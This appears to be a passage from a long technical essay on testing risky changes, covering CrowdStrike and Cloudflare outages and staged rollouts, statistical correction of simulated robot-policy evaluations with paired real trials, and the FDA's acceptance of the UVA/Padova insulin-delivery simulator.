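The objection can be put as a trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the update is faulty, *C* the loss per device if it is, *r* the chance per hour that attackers break into a device without the update, and *A* the loss if they do. If the first stage would reveal any fault, waiting *t* hours is worthwhile on average when *pC* > *rtA*, or

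*t* < *pC*/(*rA*).

Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty and a break-in is ten times as damaging as a crash. If attackers break into one unprotected device in a million each hour, it is worth waiting up to 100 hours. If they break into one in 1,000 each hour, the limit falls to six minutes. Urgency can therefore justify a much shorter stage, but even six minutes might have revealed a fault like CrowdStrike's.

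The 19 July update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour or two would have left few customers worse off.

In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike accepted that every new rule should be released in stages. The company had changed its system so that a rule goes first to a canary group and then to progressively wider groups, with a waiting period after each expansion and a rollback if problems appear. Customers also gained more control over when and where they receive updates, so a hospital can wait until others have tried a rule. However, the hospital may know less than CrowdStrike about how urgent the threat is.

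The pressure to patch quickly has grown since then. In *The Internet Brief #2*, a monthly newsletter from the data company IPinfo, João (2026) wrote that Google's threat researchers had reported an AI system that turns security patches into working attacks with no human involved. This raises *r* soon after a company publishes a patch. But João also attributed some of that November's outages to rushed patching, which raises *p*.

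### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. Two such changes caused large outages less than three weeks apart.

Cloudflare's trouble on 18 November 2025 began with a file that its servers use to judge whether a visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot). Cloudflare (2025) explains that after engineers changed the permissions on a database, a query that built the file began returning duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the servers' limit of 200.

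Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The new proxy failed and sent visitors error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots could turn away real people. A canary that counted only error pages would not have detected the fault in the old proxy.

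The engineers were making the database change gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the database and produced a bad file if that part had been changed and a good one otherwise. Each file then went to the whole network, so staging the database change gave little protection. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, which at first misled the team into suspecting an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

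The outage on 5 December followed the disclosure of a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the company had already deployed a firewall rule against the flaw on 2 December. To protect more customers, it then began increasing in stages the amount of each request the firewall could examine. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, engineers switched it off through the system that reaches every server in seconds.

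According to Cloudflare (2025), this triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The engineers had used the same off switch successfully before, but never on this type of rule, so, like CrowdStrike's rules with wildcards, those earlier uses were no evidence that this one was safe. Only customers on the old proxy who used a particular set of firewall rules lost service. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

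React users urgently needed protection, but there was no urgent need to switch off the testing tool everywhere at once. The engineers had staged the change they considered risky, but skipped the stages for one they assumed was harmless without testing it.

### What "Fail Small" changed

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". The company promised staged releases for settings as well as software, safer behaviour when a component fails, and faster emergency access for engineers. It conceded that it rarely needed to change its whole network almost instantly.

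Work on the programme also caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe software meant to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to manage. It should have requested only the address blocks awaiting deletion, but the request left one value empty, so the server returned every customer's blocks and the software began deleting them. Cloudflare's test environment hadn't revealed the fault, partly because its mock data were inadequate and partly because engineers had tested the steps a customer would take but not software acting on its own.

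The program worked through the list gradually, and 50 minutes passed before an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, making the services that depended on them unreachable. Gradual deletion limited the damage, but it wasn't a canary release because nothing automatically checked its effects. Stopping the program also didn't restore the deleted blocks. Many customers could reconnect their addresses themselves, but about 300 blocks had lost settings that Cloudflare had to restore, and this wasn't finished until about five hours after the first withdrawals. Cloudflare planned to add a system that automatically stops changes that happen too fast or too broadly.

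Cloudflare declared the programme complete on 1 May 2026, in *Code Orange* (2026). It had built Snapstone, a system that packages a settings change, releases it in stages, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare wrote that "in most cases" its internal settings changes no longer reach the network instantly. A server that receives a file it can't read should now keep using the last good one. Cloudflare also created backup ways for engineers to reach 18 key services in an emergency, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April.

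Cloudflare had split Workers, its service for running customers' programs, into separate parts for different groups of customers, and released changes to free customers first. It still planned to extend this arrangement to many more systems.

Cloudflare says that the faulty file of November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible, because the file would have caused obvious errors on the new proxy, but it is the company's own forecast. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reported that a fault on 26 November 2026 kept a small group of customers out of Cloudflare's control panel while the company continued to deliver and protect websites. In the outage a year earlier, most customers could not log in to the panel and many websites also failed. The smaller scale of the later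 fault is a little evidence for the forecast, but it may have been a different kind of fault that would have stayed small without the programme.

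## Robot policies: correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Two robots of the same model can behave differently even when they run identical software. A robot's *policy* is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and sensor readings into movements. *SPACE* (2026) describes a policy that learned to move a box from the floor to a desk from 50 demonstrations on one robot arm. The policy succeeded in 98% of trials on that arm but in only 18% on another arm of the same model. The team suspects wear, manufacturing differences and details of the setup such as cable tension.

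A simulated robot arm can differ more from a real arm than two real arms differ from each other. But a real trial needs a person to reset the objects and record the result, while a computer can run thousands of simulated trials at once. Developers can combine the two by running many simulated trials and a few real ones, and matching each real trial with a simulated trial of the same scene. They then use the average difference between the matched results to correct the simulator's error in the full set of simulated trials.

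### Why a policy behaves differently on real hardware

Much of the difference arises when the robot touches something. Real materials deform, and their friction changes with speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that simulators usually assume rigid objects and simple points of contact to save computing time. A policy can learn to exploit such shortcuts. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) found that an earlier training setup had given a gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, so any object the gripper squeezed froze in place and simulated robots succeeded with physically implausible grasps. The team reduced the coefficient to 2 as a compromise, because policies trained from scratch at low friction had failed to learn at all.

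Sensors and motors cause further errors. A real depth camera loses data at the edges of objects and becomes less accurate with distance, but many simulators add the same random noise everywhere. A simulated motor typically delivers its force at once, whereas a real one lags, has play in its gears and weakens as the battery runs down. Heat and wear also change the robot over time. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) describes a model fitted to a single arm and states that a new payload, a different mounting or a replacement motor would invalidate it.

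Robots of the same model also differ from the start. *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024) measured where the arms' bases sat on 12 robots and found that one distance ranged from 268 to 278.5 millimetres. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) explains that joints can also have different zero points, so the same command moves two robots' hands to different places. Suppose the correct command for a grasp is 30° on one robot and 34° on another. A policy that learns equally from both and can't tell which one it is controlling may settle on 32°, which is wrong for both. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends calibrating each robot's camera, tool and force sensor separately and never copying the values from one machine to another.

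### Randomising the simulator's settings

Developers often train a policy in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds, a technique called *domain randomisation*. *CTBC* (2025) used it for a wheeled, two-legged robot that climbs obstacles without seeing them, varying the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.6, the motors' strength by up to 20% either way and the delay before each movement from 0 to 20 milliseconds. A policy that works across these ranges has a good chance of working on a real robot whose properties fall within them. Aljalbout and colleagues say the technique has contributed to four-legged walking robots and champion-level racing drones.

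Randomisation covers only the properties that a simulator's designers choose to vary. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, report that the usual settings leave out static friction, the resistance that a joint must overcome before it starts to move. Policies trained with those settings did significantly worse on their real robot. Varying parameters also cannot correct a simulator whose equations are wrong. For example, a towel modelled as a rigid sheet will not fold at any friction value.

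The success rate across the randomised worlds is also an average over a range that the developers chose. A policy might succeed in 95% of those worlds but fail mostly where friction is low, so it could often fail on a customer's polished floor. A safety guarantee for a robot in use requires real data. Domain randomisation does not provide one, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*.

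### Deriving the correction

A scene is one complete test situation, including the objects, their positions, the lighting and the instruction. Let *Y* be the real result in a scene, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let *F* be the simulated result in a copy of that scene. In every scene,

*Y* = *F* + (*Y* − *F*).

The same must hold for the averages, so the real success rate equals the simulated success rate plus the average difference between reality and simulation. The developers can estimate the simulated rate from a large number of scenes, *N*. To estimate the difference, they need a smaller number, *n*, of paired scenes, in which they run both the simulator and the robot. The corrected estimate is

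(average of *F* over *N* scenes) + (average of *Y* − *F* over *n* paired scenes).

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference and the second term the rectifier. If both sets of scenes come from the same source, the simulator's average error cancels out, however large it is.

In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated scenes. The developers then run 100 paired scenes:

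| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| Simulated failure | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The robot succeeded in 12 fewer scenes than the simulator, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

*Y* − *F* is −1 in 16 scenes, +1 in four and zero in the other 80, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856. This adds 0.1856/100 to the variance of the estimate, while the 10,000 simulated scenes add only 0.80 × 0.20/10,000. The square root of the sum is 0.043, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone give 66%, plus or minus about 9.3 points.

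So 10,000 simulated trials improved the precision about as much as 20 more real ones would have. Running a million simulated trials instead would hardly improve it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 paired scenes. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) criticise existing methods because their estimates don't improve in proportion as simulated data get cheaper.

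The corrected estimate can also be written as 66 + (80 − 78), the real result plus two points. The simulator succeeded slightly less often in the paired scenes than in the full set, which suggests that the paired scenes were a little harder than average. The gain is so small because the large simulation only corrects for this chance difference in difficulty.

The adjustment is useful only if the same scenes are hard both in simulation and for the real robot. In the next table, the totals stay at 78 simulated and 66 real successes, but how often the two occur in the same scene changes. The estimate is 68% in every row.

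| Scenes where both succeed | Scenes where the results differ | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 62 | 20 | 8.5 |
| 60 | 24 | 9.3 |
| 51 | 42 | 12.5 |

With a large simulation, the correction makes the estimate more precise only when *Y* − *F* varies less than *Y* does. With 60 joint successes, it offers no gain over the real trials alone. If the simulator could not predict outcomes in individual scenes, about 51 joint successes would occur by chance, and the correction would make the estimate less precise.

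### What SureSim saved

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried this correction, using a method they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. For the additional simulations, they took more than 2,000 other objects from an existing library.

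The team tested two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the team had tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each attempt with the real arm scored between 0, for no grasp, and 1, for complete success. Every test used 60 paired evaluations. For the tomato policy, each evaluation averaged five real attempts, so 60 evaluations required 300 attempts.

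| Policy | Average real score | Correlation between paired results | Additional simulations | Real evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 700 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | About 2,100 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | About 2,100 | None |

For the tomato policy, adding simulation narrowed the interval around the estimate from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching the same width without simulation would have taken about 82 real evaluations.

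In the last test, the team left out the starting position where π₀ performed worst. The robot then succeeded almost every time, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures. The variance of the difference was 0.029, about twice the variance of the real scores, so this test resembles the bottom row of the invented example.

SureSim's guarantee is stronger than the margins in that example, which rely on a bell-curve approximation that can fail when trials are few or nearly all succeed. SureSim tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the odds are fair or worse for the gambler, who then has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten units. SureSim rejects every value against which the gambler reaches ten units. The remaining values form an interval that contains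 the true average with at least 90% probability. This holds for any number of trials and requires only that the scenes are a fair sample and that the lowest and highest possible scores are known.

Another method multiplies the simulated results by a weight, so that a poor simulator counts for less. In the invented example, the best weight is about 0.61 and would reduce the margin to 7.9 points. But developers have to estimate the weight from the same few paired trials. When Badithela and colleagues tested a version of this method on artificial data with a known average, in some cases its intervals missed that average more often than they should have.

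### Where the paired scenes come from

The correction depends mainly on drawing the paired scenes at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. If the developers run all 100 in a bright laboratory, where the robot does 12 points worse than in simulation, the formula gives 68%, plus or minus 8.5 points. But if they then send the robot to a dim warehouse, where it does 30 points worse than in simulation, the real rate may be nearer 50%. The margin doesn't include this error because it accounts only for chance variation in which scenes are drawn.

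The large set of simulated scenes must also come from the same conditions, which is hard to arrange. In SureSim's simulations, π₀ with four starting positions scored 0.820 on the team's objects but only 0.772 on the library's. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from a real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. This improves the estimate if the team's objects were an easy sample of kitchen items, but introduces an error if the library simply contains a different mix. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume a common source because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

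The method also assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty scenes on one table in one afternoon share the same light and motor temperature, so they provide less information than 20 spread across different places and days. The developers must not adjust the simulator to fit the paired results and then use those same results to measure its error. The policy and the robot must also stay the same. Results from the first arm in the *SPACE* test would have given a precise but badly wrong estimate for the second.

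### Good rankings, wrong success rates

A developer often only wants to know which of several policies is best. A simulator can show this even if all its success rates are wrong. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality and 50%, 30% and 10% in simulation, the order is right and the correlation is perfect, but every simulated rate is 30 points too low.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a milder version of this pattern in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted Veo, a model that generates videos, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement, much as the language models in software safeguards predict the next screen. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials in the whole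 study. People watched each eight-second video, real or generated, and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. In unfamiliar scenes, it correctly predicted that the strongest policy would do worst with an unfamiliar object to pick up, better with a changed background, and best with an extra toy on the table. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.86, though the predictions were again too low. The team reports that the simulator still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

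A developer could reasonably use these rankings to choose which policy to test on a real robot, but needs the success rate itself to decide whether that policy is good enough to use. This simulator was too pessimistic, but others are too optimistic, so a simulated rate is not a safe lower limit. *DreamFAR* (2026) compared policies on three tasks, with 32 real and 32 simulated episodes for each combination of policy and task. Its simulator tended to overstate progress, and in one episode the simulated robot folded a T-shirt five to ten seconds ahead of the real one. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that the models it used for comparison often showed failed grasps as successes. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though the paper measured this error against a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

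Other results from 2026 show closer agreement between simulated and real trials. *WoVR+* ran 120 real and 120 simulated trials for each of six combinations of policy and task, and the real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.97. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in 90 matched sessions, but its model received each policy's actions in advance, which is an easier test than letting the policy react to each predicted image. *RoboWorld* let eight policies react in this way, and their ranking closely matched a real-world leaderboard.

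*DreamFAR*'s correlation of 0.71 comes from only six points, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to nearly perfect. When the points come from different tasks, a simulator can also show a high correlation just by separating easy tasks from hard ones.

A high correlation between policies' averages is also a poor guide to how much the paired correction would help. A simulator and a robot might each succeed in 70 of 100 scenes, but in different ones. Their averages would match, but the simulator wouldn't help developers judge whether a particular set of scenes was hard. To find out whether a simulator can help in this way, developers have to compare results scene by scene, as SureSim does. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired estimate, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

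### Damage that an average conceals

A success rate treats all failures alike. On SureSim's scale, an arm scores 0 whether it misses a cup or knocks it to the floor without grasping it. An arm that breaks something while completing its task could score 1. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with the same success rate may differ greatly in how dangerous their failures are.

Developers could use the correction to estimate how often a robot causes harm instead of how often it succeeds, but a few real trials may not include any rare accidents. If a robot crushes someone's fingers once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 paired trials will include no such accident. The developers would then have no evidence about whether the simulator predicts these accidents correctly. A margin of 8.5 points is also about 850 times as wide as the 0.01% limit on the valve update's risk, and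 narrowing it enough would take far more driving, flying or grasping than most developers can do.

Simulation is more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for estimating how often it occurs. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then ran the policy in the video model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The team reproduced both results on a real robot with props, and one confirmed case is enough to stop a release.

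Paired trials have another drawback when failures are dangerous, because they require running the unproven policy on a real robot. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by using recordings of an older policy that is known to be safe. If the old policy turned left half the time in some situation and the new one would do so 90% of the time, each recorded left turn counts 1.8 times and each right turn 0.2 times. The weighted recordings give an upper limit on the new policy's average harm, and the policy is put into use only if that limit is low enough. A poor simulator may lead to bad candidate policies and longer testing, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

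The guarantee also covers a whole series of updates. In the simplest version, the first test may use half of the total permitted chance of error, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the limit.

However, the weights multiply with every step. Ten left turns in a row would give a recording a weight of about 357, and a few such recordings could dominate the result. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights, but if the cap takes effect, the estimated cost may be too low. The method works well only if the new policy stays close to the old one. Because the limit applies to average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still cause a rare disaster. If the new policy makes movements that the old one never made, the recordings contain no evidence about them, and the developers need a real trial in which those movements can't do much damage.

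## Automated insulin delivery: a simulator accepted in place of animal tests

Developers can first run a robot in an empty room, but they eventually have to test a drug-dosing machine on a person. Researchers working on automated insulin delivery used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, accepted a computer simulator as a substitute for the animal tests. It still required human trials, and researchers spent the next decade moving those trials from hospital rooms to patients' homes.

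People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose (sugar) from the blood. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, reports 9.5 million cases worldwide in 2025. With too little insulin, blood glucose stays high and damages the body over years. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a shortage of glucose that can lead to confusion, seizures or death within hours.

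### Why nobody can take back a dose

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level every few minutes, an algorithm uses the readings to calculate a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The algorithm adjusts later doses as new readings show the effect. In a hybrid system, the user still asks for extra insulin at meals.

Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. The algorithm can stop the pump, and the patient can eat sugar or inject glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. These measures counter the dose only if somebody notices in time, so delivering insulin is partly irreversible.

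Insulin also acts slowly, which makes a mistake harder to notice. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated test that no ethics committee would allow on a person, in which a pump jams at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour until its 300-unit reservoir is empty. In a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, glucose fell from 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) to 70, the bottom of the usual target range, in 37.5 minutes. By then the pump would have delivered about 94 units, twice what the average virtual adult uses in a day, and much of that insulin would not have taken effect yet.

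### The equations and the virtual patients

The simulator came from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, and is known as the UVA/Padova simulator. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, set out its equations. They divide the body's glucose between the blood plasma, *G*ₚ, and tissues such as muscle, *G*ₜ:

d*G*ₚ/d*t* = *P* + *R* − *B* − *E* − *k*₁*G*ₚ + *k*₂*G*ₜ

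d*G*ₜ/d*t* = −*U* + *k*₁*G*ₚ − *k*₂*G*ₜ

*P* is the glucose that the body makes, mainly in the liver, and *R* is the glucose arriving from a meal. *B* is the steady use by the brain and red blood cells, and *E* is the loss through the kidneys when the level is high. The terms with *k*₁ and *k*₂ describe glucose moving between the two parts of the body. Muscle and fat use glucose at a rate *U*, which depends on the action of insulin, *X*:

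*U* = (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*)*G*ₜ/(*K* + *G*ₜ)

d*X*/d*t* = *p*(*I* − *I*₀ − *X*)

*I* is the insulin concentration in the blood and *I*₀ is its usual level. *V*₀, *V*₁, *K* and *p* are constants that differ between patients. In the last equation, the action of insulin lags behind its concentration. Even if all the extra insulin vanished from the blood at once, *X* would fade only gradually, in proportion to e^(−*pt*), and glucose would keep leaving the blood. Other equations describe digestion and the slow passage of insulin from the skin into the blood.

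A virtual patient is a list of values for the model's 26 adjustable constants. The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It also imitates the errors of three commercial sensors and the delivery of two pumps. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*.

The developers fitted the model to unusually detailed human data. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) describes experiments at the Mayo Clinic in which volunteers ate a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while researchers infused two other labelled forms. The researchers could then estimate separately how fast glucose arrived from the gut, how fast the body made it and how fast the tissues used it. These separate estimates make the model less likely to match the total glucose level through two errors that cancel, such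 as overestimating both production and use.

However, the 2008 version was built on data from volunteers without diabetes. Visentin's doctoral thesis at Padova gives their number as 204. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that reliable figures on how the constants vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers assumed that people with diabetes vary in the same way around different averages, for example with higher glucose production. They then shifted the adult averages again to create virtual adolescents and children. Kovatchev and colleagues checked the results against real patients, including glucose traces from children.

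### What the FDA accepted in 2008

On 18 January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of automatic insulin controllers. On 17 April it allowed a human trial of a controller that had passed only simulated tests. The University of Virginia said that skipping animal trials had cut development from several years to six months.

Kovatchev and colleagues cautioned that simulation was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials", and that it would be premature to call the simulator FDA-approved. A controller that passed in simulation could proceed to a human study, where doctors would find out whether it worked.

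It was reasonable to accept simulated evidence here. Testing a small number of animals would have revealed little about how a controller performs across 300 different metabolisms. The next step was also a short study with medical staff present, so an error that the simulator missed would probably have done limited harm. Under the permission rule for the valve update, supervision lowers the loss *L*, which raises the acceptable risk before acting.

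Other research groups could use the simulator too. In a consortium funded by a diabetes charity, investigators submitted their controllers to the Jaeb Center, a separate organisation with a full copy of the simulator. Cobelli counts 140 submitted versions from about 16 projects, almost nine per project. Having another organisation run the tests prevents developers from reporting only their best results. But a team that revises its controller after each attempt may fit it to the quirks of the same 300 virtual patients, which is another reason to require human data.

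### From the hospital bed to the hotel

The first multinational study took place in adults in 2008 and 2009. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team designed the controller entirely in simulation, then compared it with conventional treatment, in which the patient or doctor decides the doses.

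Hospital studies limited the patients as well as the controller. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes a 32-hour study of ten patients, who ate five meals that weren't announced to the algorithm. Staff tested each patient's blood every hour through a vein. The tests protected the patients, though in the jammed-pump simulation the most sensitive patient reached 70 mg/dl in less than an hour. They also kept patients around their beds for much of the time, so the study gave little information about exercise or ordinary activity.

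The same team found the simulator useful for satisfying regulators but not for tuning its controller. The FDA had accepted the virtual patients as representative of a population, but the team was most interested in the extreme patients for whom its controller failed.

Researchers next moved the trials to hotels and other places outside hospital. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the first outpatient trials of a wearable system began in October 2011. They lasted two days, and staff monitored the patients remotely. Patients could move around more freely, but help was still close and the short trials limited how long a fault could cause harm.

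### Errors that human trials exposed

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that real patients had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual ones, so the simulator had underestimated this danger. In the developers' earlier tests, it had reproduced the glucose readings of adults in whom researchers deliberately induced moderate hypoglycaemia, but it did not do as well for patients who were eating meals and receiving automatic doses.

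Dalla Man and colleagues thought the likely cause was the equation for *U*. Insulin seems to have a stronger effect on the tissues when glucose falls below a certain level, and the 2008 version did not include this change. The 2013 version replaces *X* with *X*(1 + *r* × risk). The risk term is zero at or above the patient's usual glucose level, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing at 60 mg/dl. The 2013 version also includes glucagon, which the body releases to raise glucose again.

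The team also changed the virtual patients' starting glucose level. The 2008 patients had an average usual level of 140 mg/dl, but the target in clinical trials was about 120, so the virtual patients' glucose had further to fall before they were in danger.

The developers compared the new version of the simulator with 96 glucose records from 24 patients, each of whom ate a dinner and a breakfast on two occasions. The simulated frequency of hypoglycaemia now matched the patients' well. This is good evidence that the developers had fixed the known problem, but the test covered few patients and only two kinds of meal.

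The simulator also did not account for the time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, notes that in the 2008 and 2013 versions the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real patients respond differently at different times of day, and many have a rise in glucose around dawn. Dalla Man and colleagues stated that the FDA had accepted both versions for single-meal scenarios only, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) extended the valid range to a single day.

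By then patients were using these systems for months. Thabit and Hovorka (2016) write in *Coming of age* that a patient's insulin requirement can vary from day to day between a third and three times the usual amount. A controller for home use has to cope with that variation, and a one-day simulation can't show whether it does.

### Home use and the six-month trial

Kovatchev, in *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018), describes home trials lasting a month or more and separate studies in young children. The first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's 670G, reached patients in 2017. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* points out that the main trial behind the 670G tested safety at home but had no comparison group. Such a trial can reveal frequent injuries, but it can't separate the device's effect from the effect of extra attention from doctors.

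In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 patients aged 14 to 71, 112 to an automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Both groups used the equipment in daily life for six months. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

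| | Before the trial | During the six months |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 61% | 71% |
| Pump and sensor only | 59% | 59% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the automated system increased time in the target range by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or more than two and a half hours a day. Patients using it also spent slightly less time in hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below 70 mg/dl.

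Nobody in either group had a severe episode of hypoglycaemia. But 112 people using the automated system for six months adds up to only 56 years of use, so the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one severe episode every 19 years of use. One patient using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, after a problem with the pump's equipment. Such problems can prevent a patient from receiving the right dose even when the algorithm calculates it correctly.

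Based on this trial, the FDA approved the system for patients aged 14 and over. Nobody knew whether younger patients would benefit as much, so researchers ran another randomised trial in children aged 6 to 13. That trial was still necessary even though the simulator had included 100 virtual children since 2008.

### Judging a model for a stated use

The FDA accepted the insulin simulator before it had a general method for judging such models. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published such a method, the V&V 40 standard, in 2018, and the FDA built on it in guidance issued in November 2023. The FDA's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) explains how the standard and the guidance relate.

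A developer first states a precise question about the real world. "Does this controller avoid severe hypoglycaemia after a single meal in adults?" is about right, but "Is the pump safe?" is too broad. The developer then describes the context of use, meaning what the model will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question.

The developer then rates the risk of relying on the model. This depends on the model's influence, meaning how much of the decision rests on it, and on the consequence of a wrong decision for the patient. The FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Three uses of the insulin simulator might receive these ratings:

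| Use | Influence of the model | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which controller to develop further | Low, if laboratory results also count | Low, because the team loses time |
| Permitting a short hospital study without animal tests | High | Medium, because staff can treat the patient |
| Permitting home use without human trials | High | High, because the patient may be asleep and alone |

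The same equations could be good enough for the first two uses and inadequate for the third, in keeping with Rykiel's view of validation.

A simulator needs both verification and validation. Verification checks that the software solves the equations correctly, which requires no patients. Validation compares the results with real-world data that the developers did not use to build the model. For a collection of virtual patients, developers may compare the whole group with a real population without validating each virtual patient. The insulin simulator could therefore be acceptable to a regulator and still be of little help with an unusual patient.

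For each aspect of the validation, the developer defines levels of rigour and chooses one to suit the risk. For example, a laboratory test could use one sample, several, or a statistically meaningful number. The FDA recommends that the developer justify the plan before doing the work and afterwards assess whether the results are good enough. That depends partly on how close the predictions come to a safety limit. An error of 10 mg/dl matters little when predicted glucose is 150 mg/dl but could conceal hypoglycaemia when it is 75.

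The guidance leaves developers and the agency to discuss how much evidence a particular device needs. It covers only models built from physical or biological principles, so it would exclude a patient simulator made by training a neural network on medical records. For drugs, the FDA's January 2025 draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* proposes a separate seven-step assessment of AI models, including checks that a model remains credible over time.

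### How far acceptance should extend

Supporters of wider acceptance make a good argument that the tests simulation would replace are often poor. A few healthy animals can't represent the variety of human patients, and in 2006 the antibody TGN1412 made six volunteers critically ill after monkeys had tolerated it. In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal testing of drugs, starting with antibodies of this general kind, and proposed computer models as one of the replacements. If a simulator predicts human results better than animal tests do, requiring animal tests delays treatment without making patients safer.

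The insulin simulator has also been used beyond its original purpose. Cobelli lists its use in supporting the FDA's 2016 decision to let patients base insulin doses on the Dexcom G5 sensor without a confirming finger-prick test. Those simulations modelled behaviour as well as metabolism, combining 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as how often a person checks glucose and which alarms are on. Repeating them for people who can't feel hypoglycaemia coming brought the total to 40,000 combinations.

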